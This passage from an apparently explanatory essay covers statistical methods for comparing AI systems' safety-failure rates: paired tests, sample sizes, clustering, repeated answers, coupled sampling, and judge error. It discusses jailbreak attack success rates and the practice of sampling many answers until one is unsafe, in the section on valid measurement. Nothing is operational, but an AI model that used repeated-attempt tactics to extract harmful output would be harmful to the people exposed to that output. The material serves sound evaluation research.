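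Despite that gain, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing, and only 3 of those differences remained significant after a correction for making 15 comparisons. A safety evaluator who compares two systems in 16 policy areas needs a similar correction, because 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of producing at least one false positive.

### McNemar's test

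The standard significance test for paired binary outcomes, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one system fails. Prompts on which both systems fail or neither does affect the two failure rates equally, so any difference between the rates comes from a difference between the numbers of A-only and B-only failures.

If the two systems had equal failure rates in the population, a discordant prompt would be equally likely to go either way. In the running example, the 30 discordant prompts would behave like 30 tosses of a fair coin, and the evaluator observed a split of 25 to 5. The exact version of the test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven. Five or fewer heads in 30 tosses has a probability of 0.00016, and doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.0003. The approximate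 version uses a normal curve in place of coin tosses:

z = (25 − 5)/√(25 + 5) = 3.65,

which also gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The unpaired analysis of the same data gives z = 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.009.

The two versions agree here because a smooth curve closely approximates the probabilities for 30 coin tosses. With fewer discordant prompts, they can disagree badly. Suppose a safety test of 1,000 prompts produced only four discordant ones, all failures by A. The normal approximation gives z = 4/√4 = 2 and a p-value of 0.046, which most researchers would call significant. But four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so the exact p-value is 0.125. With fewer than six discordant prompts, the exact test cannot reach the 5% level, however many prompts the safety test contains. Safety tests often have many prompts and few failures, so an evaluator has to check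 the number of discordant prompts before trusting the approximation. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, a study that compares classifiers, uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the approximation when there are fewer than 20 discordant cases.

The exact test errs in the other direction. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would reject a true hypothesis in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The approximate test exceeded its intended limit of 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The exact test never went above 3.7%, so it misses real differences more often than it has to. Fagerland and his coauthors recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It stayed below 5% in every scenario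 and had almost as much power as the approximate test. For the split of 25 to 5, the mid-p value is 0.0002, and for the four A-only failures it is 0.06.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact test to real safety data. It studied a shortcut that speeds up some language models by running fewer of their subnetworks for each word. Each model received the same 472 harmful requests with and without the shortcut, wrapped in text that told it not to refuse. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the shortcut turned 101 safe answers into harmful ones and 14 harmful answers into safe ones, which raised the rate of harmful answers by 18.4 percentage points. The paired standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 points if the two sets had come from separate samples, though a model and its modified version are likely to be more alike than two unrelated systems.

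Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also ran the unmodified models more than once, with the requests in a different order. Although the models always picked the most probable next word, some answers changed from safe to harmful and others from harmful to safe. Qwen1.5-MoE had 9 changes of the first kind and 11 of the second. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had 12 and 4, which gives a p-value of 0.046 with the normal approximation and 0.077 with the exact test. An analyst using the normal approximation and a 0.05 threshold could have wrongly concluded that the model had become less safe. Discordant prompts are therefore to be expected even when nothing has changed, and only an imbalance between the two kinds of change is evidence of a difference.

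A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two systems are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues would claim that a change made no important difference only if the whole 90% confidence interval lay within 3 percentage points of zero.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level (a power of 80%), an evaluator needs approximately n prompts, where

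n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/δ² = 7.85 × Var(d)/δ².

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, in standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the estimate would fall below the threshold half the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the true difference reduces this to 20%. With the variance from the running example, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 581 prompts if both systems answer the same ones, and 1,139 prompts per system if they answer separate ones. With 1,000 prompts per system, the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is about 1.5 points for paired data and 2.1 points for unpaired data.

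Miller writes out Var(d) in this formula as prompt variation and answer variation. In the worked example, two systems have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no answer variation. Miller says that pairing lowers the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, so a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. There is an arithmetic slip here, because the covariance is 1/24 and the paired variance is therefore 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. Pairing halves the variance in this example, and about 727 questions are enough.

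*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) used the paired formula to check public rankings of language models. Its main data set covers five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests of reasoning, common sense and arithmetic, giving 40 comparisons. All the tests score correctness, so the results may not carry over to refusals. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with the middle half of the comparisons between 1.60 and 2.75. Theory predicts a reduction because, when two systems have similar rates, pairing multiplies the required number of questions by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their results. A ratio of 2.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53.

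Kotawala wrongly attributes the unpaired formula to Miller. Miller states that the power calculation assumes a paired analysis, and the formula subtracts twice the covariance. The figure of 2.15 is a sound comparison of paired and unpaired calculations, but it does not measure an improvement on Miller's method.

Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved, meaning that the test had fewer questions than the formula requires for the observed gap. All 7 gaps of up to 2 percentage points were unresolved, as were 4 of the 10 between 2 and 5 points, but none of the 23 larger ones were. This standard is stricter than statistical significance because the estimate has to be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In one comparison close to the significance threshold, gemma-7B scored 0.46 points higher than Llama-3-8B on a test of 10,042 questions, with 295 discordant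 questions in its favor and 249 against. The p-value was 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact test. Detecting a gap that small with 80% power would take about 20,000 questions.

Kotawala also warns of an error that halves the calculated number of prompts. Someone with only an unpaired calculator may multiply its answer by 1 − ρ. This works if the calculator includes the variance of both systems' rates, but if it includes only one, the result is half of what it should be. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028, but the faulty shortcut gives 515.

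The algebra is right, but Kotawala's claim that three common tools lead users toward the error is doubtful. Kotawala's table lists a 1988 textbook formula, the program G*Power and the R function pwr.2p.test as each returning 736 per group for this example. An ordinary unpaired comparison needs about 1,470 per group, so a tool that returned 736 would be wrong even before anyone adjusted for pairing. R Documentation's *pwr.2p.test* defines the result as the number of observations per sample, so there is no obvious reason for it to be half the required size. A similar function built into R gives the full number. In UVA StatLab's *2 Proportion tests*, it returns 1,674 per group for rates of 30% and 25% at 90% power, where the halved formula would give 836. An evaluator can avoid the issue by calculating Var(d) directly from a pilot test in which both systems answer the same prompts.

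### Related prompts

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, which pairing does not ensure. Suppose a test contains 50 harmful requests, each in 20 wordings. Pairing cancels whatever makes a request hard for both systems, but not a weakness that only A has, such as a tendency to help with one kind of fraud. That weakness would show up in all 20 wordings of a request, so the evaluator would count it 20 times.

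Clustered standard errors correct for this. A cluster is a group of related prompts, and Miller's formula for the paired difference is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_{i in c} (d_i − D) ]² ),

where D is the average difference over all prompts. The ordinary formula squares each prompt's deviation from D separately. This one adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all point the same way, the sum is large and so is its square.

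The threefold increase that Miller found on the reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, was for a single model's score. The increase was 1.9-fold on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, and only 1.1-fold on a second reading test. A paired difference may need less correction than a single score, because pairing already removes the effect of a passage being difficult for both systems.

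When all clusters have the same size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, called the design effect. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how similar d is within a cluster. If the running example used 50 requests, each worded 20 ways, and the ICC were 0.1, the design effect would be 2.9. The standard error would rise from 0.54 to 0.93 points, and the confidence interval would run from 0.2 to 3.8 points. McNemar's test would no longer be valid, because the 30 discordant prompts would not be independent.

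Because m multiplies the ICC, even a tiny ICC matters when clusters are large. Kotawala took the ten best open models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and compared each model with the next in the ranking. Of the 9 comparisons, 4 were unresolved when the questions were treated as independent and 6 when the subjects were treated as clusters. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that would take only 433 questions to establish if the questions were independent. But much of the gap came from particular subjects. The ICC was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to 13,621. An estimate from 14 clusters is rough, but when Kotawala redrew the subjects at random 1,000 times, 5 or 6 comparisons were unresolved in all but one draw.

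This correction treats the 14 subjects as a random sample of the subjects that could have been on the test, so it is too strict for someone who cares only about those 14. Another of Kotawala's checks has the same problem. It used four bands of question difficulty as clusters and left all 9 comparisons unresolved, but those bands cover the whole range of difficulty and are not a random sample. The result is therefore not an argument against grouping prompts by difficulty. Clustering is easier to justify for rewordings of a request, because the evaluator could have chosen many other requests.

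### When the same prompts are not an option

An analyst who has only published results can't know the covariance if the two developers report failure rates on different random subsets of a test, or report the rates without the result for each prompt. The analyst then has to add the two variances, as Miller does for the unpaired case. Developers could easily prevent this by running the same prompts and publishing a 0 or 1 for each.

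The test itself can also make it hard to give both systems the same prompts. A person trying to talk a system into an unsafe answer usually adapts each message to the system's last reply. Both systems can receive the same opening request, but the conversations soon diverge, and after that they have only the attacker and the goal in common.

Matching is most clearly justified when a test measures people. An evaluator might want to know whether novices get further with a dangerous laboratory procedure with help from system A than with help from system B. A participant who has completed the task with A is no longer a novice at it, so they can't repeat it with B as one. Giving them a different task would require two equally hard tasks, and general skills from the first could still carry over. The evaluator is in the same position as a clinical researcher, and pairing people by experience or by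 their score on a preliminary test is justified for the same reason as in medicine.

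## The case for repeating answers

Giving both systems the same prompts leaves answer variation untouched, but averaging several answers to each prompt reduces it.

If each system gives K answers to each of n prompts, the variance formula for same-prompt pairing shortens to

(ω² + σ²/K)/n,

where ω² is Var(p_A − p_B), the prompt variation that remains after pairing, and σ² is E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)], the answer variation of the two systems added together. The case for repeating answers is strongest if σ² is usually larger than ω².

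### How large the answer variation is

The main evidence comes from Wang, who compared every model with every other model on many tests, more than 100,000 pairs in all, and split the variance of each paired difference into a part from answer variation (σ²) and a part from prompt variation (ω²). The analysis concentrates on pairs with similar scores, because a large gap is clear without a precise comparison. On most tests, σ² was larger than ω². On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each problem, the standard error from prompt variation was typically less than half of that from answer variation.

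The table shows Wang's rounded figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, when two typical models each solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
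| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging remove different parts of the variance. In this example each part is about half of the total, so either method alone lowers the standard error only from 6 to 4 points. Using both removes nearly all of the variance.

Repeating answers can help more when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software tasks. The standard error from prompt variation was about a sixth of that from answer variation, so averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total error to about a quarter. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five successive snapshots of each run raised this to 3.5.

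Wang suggests that ω² is small because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the same questions are hard for different models. This may not hold for safety, since all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness. Two developers may train their systems to refuse different requests, which would make ω² larger.

Whether a model refuses a given request can vary from one answer to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request with five random seeds (starting values for the random number generator) at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of requests got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. At a temperature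 of 0, between 5% and 12% did, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

The variation was concentrated in certain topics. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The balance between σ² and ω² may therefore depend on which harms a test covers. Larsen did not measure ω² for pairs of models, so these results show that answer variation matters for refusals, but not that it is the larger part of the variance in a paired comparison.

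Answers can vary even more for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of the agent configurations tested finished their task in some runs but not in others. The figure ranged from 18% to 72% across the four tasks.

### How many answers per prompt

Miller recommends increasing K, the number of answers per prompt, until σ²/K is small compared with the prompt variation, because further answers then have little effect. For a single system whose failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prompt variation is 1/12 and the answer variation is 1/6. Compared with one answer per prompt, two lower the variance by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths, but more answers can never lower it by more than two thirds.

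A paired comparison justifies more answers per prompt, because pairing has already reduced the variation between prompts. If the failure probabilities of two such systems have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/3. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers then lower the variance by 40% and four lower it by 60%. The reduction approaches 80% as the number of answers grows.

Miller applies this to a test with 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This calculation repeats Miller's slip of using 1/9 for ω² where the assumptions give 1/12, and the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with unlimited answers per question, the test could not detect a difference smaller than 5.7 points with that power. Using the same total number of answers as ten per question,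 a test with 1,980 questions and one answer to each could detect a difference of 4.1 points.

An evaluator can estimate ω² and σ² from a pilot test with a few answers per prompt, but the obvious estimate of ω² is too high. Suppose two systems both fail on every prompt with probability 0.5, so that ω² is zero. With five answers per prompt, each system's share of unsafe answers has a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05, so the difference between the two shares has a variance of 0.1 across prompts. An evaluator who used this as the estimate of ω² would wrongly conclude that the systems have different weaknesses. Adding prompts would not help, because the expected estimate is 0.1 for any number of prompts.

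To correct the estimate, the analyst subtracts the answer variation that remains after averaging. For each system, the analyst computes s(1 − s) on each prompt, where s is the share of unsafe answers, averages the results over the prompts, and divides by K − 1. The analyst then adds the two systems' results and subtracts the sum from the estimate. In the example, s(1 − s) averages 0.2 for each system, so each contributes 0.2/4 = 0.05, and the corrected estimate is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The divisor is K − 1 because s(1 − s) is too low on average when K is small. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate had an error of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

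The correction is useful for choosing K or estimating how much precision more answers could add. The standard error of the difference should be calculated without it, because the standard error should include the answer variation that remains after averaging.

A cruder method is to run the whole test several times and measure how much the total score changes. This wastes information. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five answers to each, the resulting estimate of answer variation was about 500 times as variable as one based on the answers to each question. This method also leaves out prompt variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 points with 80% power, and 36 runs for 1 point. Those numbers account only for variation between runs of the same tasks, so they are too low for an evaluator who wants to generalize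 to other tasks.

### New prompts or more answers

Suppose an evaluator can afford B answers from each system. With K answers per prompt, there are B/K prompts, and the variance of the difference becomes

(ω² + σ²/K)/(B/K) = (Kω² + σ²)/B.

Answer variation contributes σ²/B to the variance however the evaluator divides the budget, but each extra answer per prompt increases the contribution of prompt variation. If new prompts cost nothing, it is therefore best to collect one answer to each of as many prompts as possible. This holds even if σ² is much larger than ω², although repeating answers then reduces precision only slightly. For example, if σ² is three times ω², collecting two answers to each of half as many prompts raises the variance by 25%.

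Messing tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design with the same budget that added new questions first. According to the formula, tripling K can multiply the standard error by at most √3, or about 1.7. Ratios above that probably arose because the better design also varied the instructions once it had run out of new questions.

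New prompts are seldom free, since someone has to write them and check that a safe system should refuse them. Let c be the cost of one new prompt, measured in units of the cost of collecting and judging one answer from each system. The evaluator then wants to minimize (ω² + σ²/K)(c + K), and the best number of answers per prompt is

K = √(c × σ²/ω²).

In the running example, ω² and σ² add up to 0.0296, but they cannot be estimated separately from one answer per prompt. The table shows three possible splits. All three give a standard error of 0.54 points with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and 0.17 points with one answer to each of 10,000.

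| Answer variation's share of the paired variance | Standard error with 1,000 prompts, 10 answers each | Best K if a prompt costs as much as 10 pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.48 points | 2 |
| 50% | 0.40 points | 3 |
| 75% | 0.31 points | 5 or 6 |

Rewording existing requests is easier than writing new ones and can reveal failures that repetition misses. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, asked five models harmful questions in several wordings. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests that got a safe answer in the original wording got an unsafe one in some other wording. Repeating the original wording five times revealed no new failures in 370 cases. But the repeats used a temperature of 0, where answers vary least, so they would probably have revealed more at a normal temperature. Rewordings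 also require clustered standard errors.

If the target is a fixed list of prompts and every prompt has been run, any remaining error comes from variation in the answers. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) show that repeating only some of the prompts can be enough. They estimate the average score over 4,400 planned runs, five for each of 880 programming tasks, from only 1,100 runs. One run of each task may give an accurate estimate, but the evaluator can't tell how accurate it is without knowing whether other runs would agree. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once, use the other 220 runs to repeat a random quarter of the tasks, and calculate the confidence interval from how often the two runs disagree. This gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 of the runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. An evaluator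 who wants to generalize to a wider population doesn't need repeats to calculate a confidence interval, because the spread of results across randomly drawn prompts already reflects variation in both prompts and answers.

Another option is to repeat some prompts more than others. *Position* (2025) proposes a small pilot, after which each prompt gets further answers in proportion to the standard deviation of its pilot answers. A prompt with a failure probability of 0.5 would get about 3.6 times as many as one with a probability of 0.02. This is efficient if the pilot measures the standard deviations well, but it can badly underestimate the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on every prompt with probability 0.05 and the pilot has five answers per prompt. The pilot finds no failures on 77% of the prompts, so they get no further answers and their estimated failure rates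 stay at zero. If the other prompts each get 45 more answers and the evaluator averages the failure rates of all the prompts, the estimate will be about 1.5% instead of 5%. Leaving the pilot answers out of the final estimate and giving every prompt at least a few new ones would avoid this bias.

### Giving both systems the same random numbers

Averaging more answers reduces the effect of chance. An evaluator can also reduce it by using the same random numbers for both systems. People who run computer simulations often do this when they compare two scenarios, such as an epidemic with and without a vaccine. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that the two results then tend to rise and fall together, so their difference varies less.

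*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the sampler picks one. A common type of sampler adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. At each step, coupled generation uses the same random numbers for both systems. The systems then pick the same token if their probabilities are the same, and usually do if their probabilities are similar. Each system still picks tokens with its own probabilities, so neither failure rate changes.

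In the simplest case, each system chooses between a safe and an unsafe answer to a prompt in a single step. Suppose A fails with probability p_A = 0.3 and B with probability p_B = 0.2, and both use the same random number between 0 and 1. A fails if the number is below 0.3, and B fails if it is below 0.2. B then never fails alone, and A fails alone with probability 0.1, so the difference between their results has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With separate random numbers, the variance would be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.37.

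For any one prompt, the two variances satisfy

Var(difference, independent answers) = Var(difference, coupled answers) + 2Cov(Y_A, Y_B),

where Y_A and Y_B are the outcomes of the coupled answers. In the example, both systems fail with probability 0.2, so the covariance is 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.14, and 0.09 + 2 × 0.14 is 0.37. For a whole test, the saving is twice the average of these covariances within prompts. Corvelo Benz and colleagues state the identity with the covariance across all prompts and random numbers, which is too large if both systems already answer the same prompts. It includes Cov(p_A, p_B), which same-prompt pairing has already removed. The proof treats independently generated answers as uncorrelated, and this is true on any one prompt but not across easy and hard ones.

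The reported savings come from measured errors and do not depend on the identity. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same accuracy when comparing two versions of Meta's Llama model, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice computer science questions. The saving was up to 75% for more similar models, equivalent to halving the standard error with the same number of samples. There was essentially no saving when the models were very different.

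Answers in that multiple-choice test were single letters. In a long answer, the two systems will eventually pick different tokens, and the shared random numbers then have less effect because the systems are continuing different texts. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, tested coupling on answers of up to 768 tokens, comparing a small model with three later versions of itself. The error was 83–87% of what it was with independent answers, equivalent to needing about 23–32% fewer samples for the same error. Another method lowered the error more, to 72–77%, equivalent to 40–49% fewer samples. It takes a complete answer from the original model and lets the later version reuse it with a probability that preserves the later version's own behavior.

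Reusing whole answers also reduces the number of judgments needed, which helps when judging is expensive. If both systems give the same answer to a prompt, their difference is zero whatever the judge would have decided, so nobody needs to judge that answer. Zhang and colleagues could skip 60–80% of the judgments that remained after removing duplicates when the model had only 10 steps of extra training, but only 6–7% after 250 steps, when the model had changed more.

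To use coupled generation, the evaluator must control the sampler or have access to the probability of every token. The two systems must also share a vocabulary and be similar enough to make mostly the same choices. A developer comparing a model with a retrained or compressed version of it can often meet these requirements, but an outside evaluator comparing two companies' products through their public interfaces usually can't. The method is also better suited to comparing failure rates than to tests where a judge picks the better of two answers. In such tests, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling changed how often each model won and sometimes changed the ranking.

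An evaluator should share random numbers between the two systems on each prompt, but still draw new ones for the next prompt. If prompts share random numbers, the differences on separate prompts are no longer independent, and the usual standard error is wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model got right or wrong together. In 12 experiments that used a separate seed for each answer, no grouping was detectable. Strong grouping appeared when all the questions in one run through the test shared a seed, because a random number that favored the letter B on one question also favored it on others.

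### Why lowering the temperature is no substitute

Lowering the temperature can reduce answer variation with less compute than repeating answers, since a model at a temperature of 0 always picks the most probable token. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. It can turn answer variation into prompt variation, which repeated answers can't reduce, and it can change the failure rate itself.

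Miller's example is a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The prompt variation is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below. The average score is still 50%, but the prompt variation rises to 1/4, three times the variance an evaluator could have approached by averaging repeated answers at the original temperature. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, setting the temperature to 0 also changes the average score, from 67% to 75%.

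Wang observed the first effect on a test about predicting what computer programs do. Answer variation was the larger part of the paired variance at a temperature of 0.8, and prompt variation was the larger part at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both temperatures.

The change in the failure rate is the more serious problem for safety tests, because most failure probabilities are below one half. A system that fails with probability 0.4 on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest has a failure rate of 4%. If a single step determines whether it refuses, it would refuse every time at a temperature of 0, and its measured failure rate would be zero. But people who use it at a normal temperature would still get unsafe answers to 4% of such prompts. Real answers involve many steps, so the effect is harder to predict and can go in either direction. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance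 was rarest at the highest temperature, possibly because those answers were less coherent.

When the whole answer is one token, the evaluator can read that token's probability, which removes answer variation without changing the temperature. This works for multiple-choice questions if the evaluator can see the probabilities, but not for most safety tests, where a judge has to read a full answer to decide whether it is harmful.

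## The objection that precision is not the main problem

Giving both systems the same prompts reduces the standard error, and so does collecting several answers to each prompt. But if a test counts the wrong thing, these steps only make the estimate of that wrong thing more precise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem undermines many published safety comparisons.

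### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues study the attack success rate, a safety-failure rate for prompts that try to get around a system's safeguards (jailbreaks). Each reported rate estimates some population quantity, and they give two conditions for comparing the estimates. Conceptual coherence requires that a difference between the population quantities would be evidence about which system is safer. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately.

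Their analogy is a trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Suppose the survival rates are 65% and 40%. The new treatment may be no better, because its patients were followed for one year less. Enrolling more patients would make the difference more statistically significant but still would not show whether the new treatment is better.

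The prompts themselves can make a safety comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published set of "harmful" prompts. Answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A system that answers more of these prompts may just be more helpful, and pairing can't correct this because both systems get the same unsuitable prompts.

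### Counting a prompt as failed if any answer fails

Some tests collect many answers to each prompt and count the prompt as failed if at least one answer is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two test procedures on one model, in which the procedure that picked the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each prompt had a success rate of 89%, and the one that used a single answer had a rate of 31%. If each answer to a prompt had a 1% chance of being unsafe, 392 answers would include at least one unsafe answer 98% of the time.

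If a prompt has failure probability p, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Averaging repeated answers estimates the same failure rate more precisely, but this formula describes a different quantity, and two systems can rank differently on it. Suppose system A fails with probability 0.4 on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, while system B fails with probability 0.02 on every prompt. The average failure rate is 4% for system A and 2% for system B.

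| Answers per prompt | A: prompts with at least one unsafe answer | B: prompts with at least one unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 86.7% |

A can never fail on more than a tenth of the prompts, but B will fail on all of them given enough answers. With ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, A's average failure rate is 2 percentage points higher than B's, a difference of 4.6 standard errors. If the evaluator counts prompts with at least one unsafe answer, A's rate is 8.4 points lower, a difference of 5.4 standard errors. The same 20,000 answers therefore give two highly significant results in opposite directions.

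Both results are correct. The average rate describes the risk from people who ask once, and the other rate describes the risk from someone who keeps asking. The evaluator has to choose the rate that fits the threat and use the same number of answers per prompt, N, for both systems. Otherwise B, with ten answers per prompt, would look nine times as unsafe as an identical copy with one.

A model's settings also affect the two quantities differently. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, the average rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

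Counting a prompt as failed if any of its answers is judged unsafe also amplifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. With 50 answers per prompt and independent mistakes, about 39.5% of prompts would count as failed even if every answer were safe. The average share of answers flagged as unsafe would be off by only 1 percentage point.

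### How much depends on the scorer

Nguyen and colleagues also applied three scoring procedures to the same 150 cases, 50 harmful requests to each of three small open models. A keyword check, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals, gave a success rate of 96%. A trained classifier gave 63%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave 3%.

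Sampling error is small by comparison. The standard error of a rate from 150 independent cases is at most 4 percentage points, or at most 7 if only the 50 requests count as independent. Much of the disagreement came from answers that neither refused nor helped. Of the 50 answers the classifier selected from one model, 31 only restated the request.

A constant correction could not reconcile the scorers, because no scorer was always the strictest. In another part of the experiment, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and the language model found 56. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the scorers against independent human labels, so the disagreement alone does not show which was right. Part of the disagreement also comes from different definitions of success, since a system can fail to refuse without giving useful help.

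The effect on comparisons between models was smaller. Averaged over all the jailbreak conditions, the three scorers ranked the three models in the same order. But the gap between the two safest models was 29 points with the keyword check, 3 with the classifier and 13 with the language model.

Judges may agree closely about one kind of behavior and much less about another. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to judge the answers of 21 open models. The correlation between the judges' ratings was 0.990 for over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts) but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave indirect help or combined help with a disclaimer.

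On a test of hateful content, one judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% (95% confidence interval ±0.02 points). The other gave it 1.12%, about ten times as high and far outside that interval. Al Hasan and Biswas report that a human checked 50 disagreements and agreed with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. These counts can't both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50 cases, because the human could agree with only one judge each time. The check therefore doesn't establish which judge was better.

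The choice of judge sometimes matters little. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, two judges scored the same 15,822 answers and found overall unsafe rates of 53.6% and 50.0%. Their rates for individual models correlated at 0.989. The choice probably mattered less here because failures were common. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would raise a rate of 50% only to 50.5%, but it would raise a rate of 0.1% to about 1.1%.

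### Adding the judge to the standard error

An evaluator can treat the choice of judge as another source of random error by using several judges and several wordings of their instructions, as Messing does in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones. The ordinary errors leave out variation from the choice of judge, the wording of its instructions, and how both interact with particular answers.

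*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Messing for the claim that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. That range comes from an earlier version of Messing's paper. Both it and the range in the later version describe particular applications, so neither is a general correction factor.

Messing also found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew, because more data does not reduce the error from relying on a single judge.

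Even the corrected standard errors do not account for a bias that all the judges share, or for the chance that the prompts miss an important kind of harm. They also exclude interactions between the judge and the system under test, such as a judge being stricter with one system's style of answer. These interactions matter most for a comparison because they can affect the two systems differently, while an error that affects both equally may cancel.

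### What pairing cancels

Let r be a system's true failure rate and m the rate that the judge reports. Let t be the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then m = tr + f(1 − r). For systems A and B, the reported difference is

Same judge errors: m_A − m_B = (t − f)(r_A − r_B)

Different judge errors: m_A − m_B = (t_A − f_A)r_A − (t_B − f_B)r_B + (f_A − f_B)

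When the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the false alarms cancel. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by t − f, where t is the probability that the judge flags an unsafe answer and f is the probability that it flags a safe one. This shrinks the difference but keeps its sign as long as t is greater than f. When the error rates differ between systems, the gap in false-alarm rates, f_A − f_B, is added almost in full to the measured difference.

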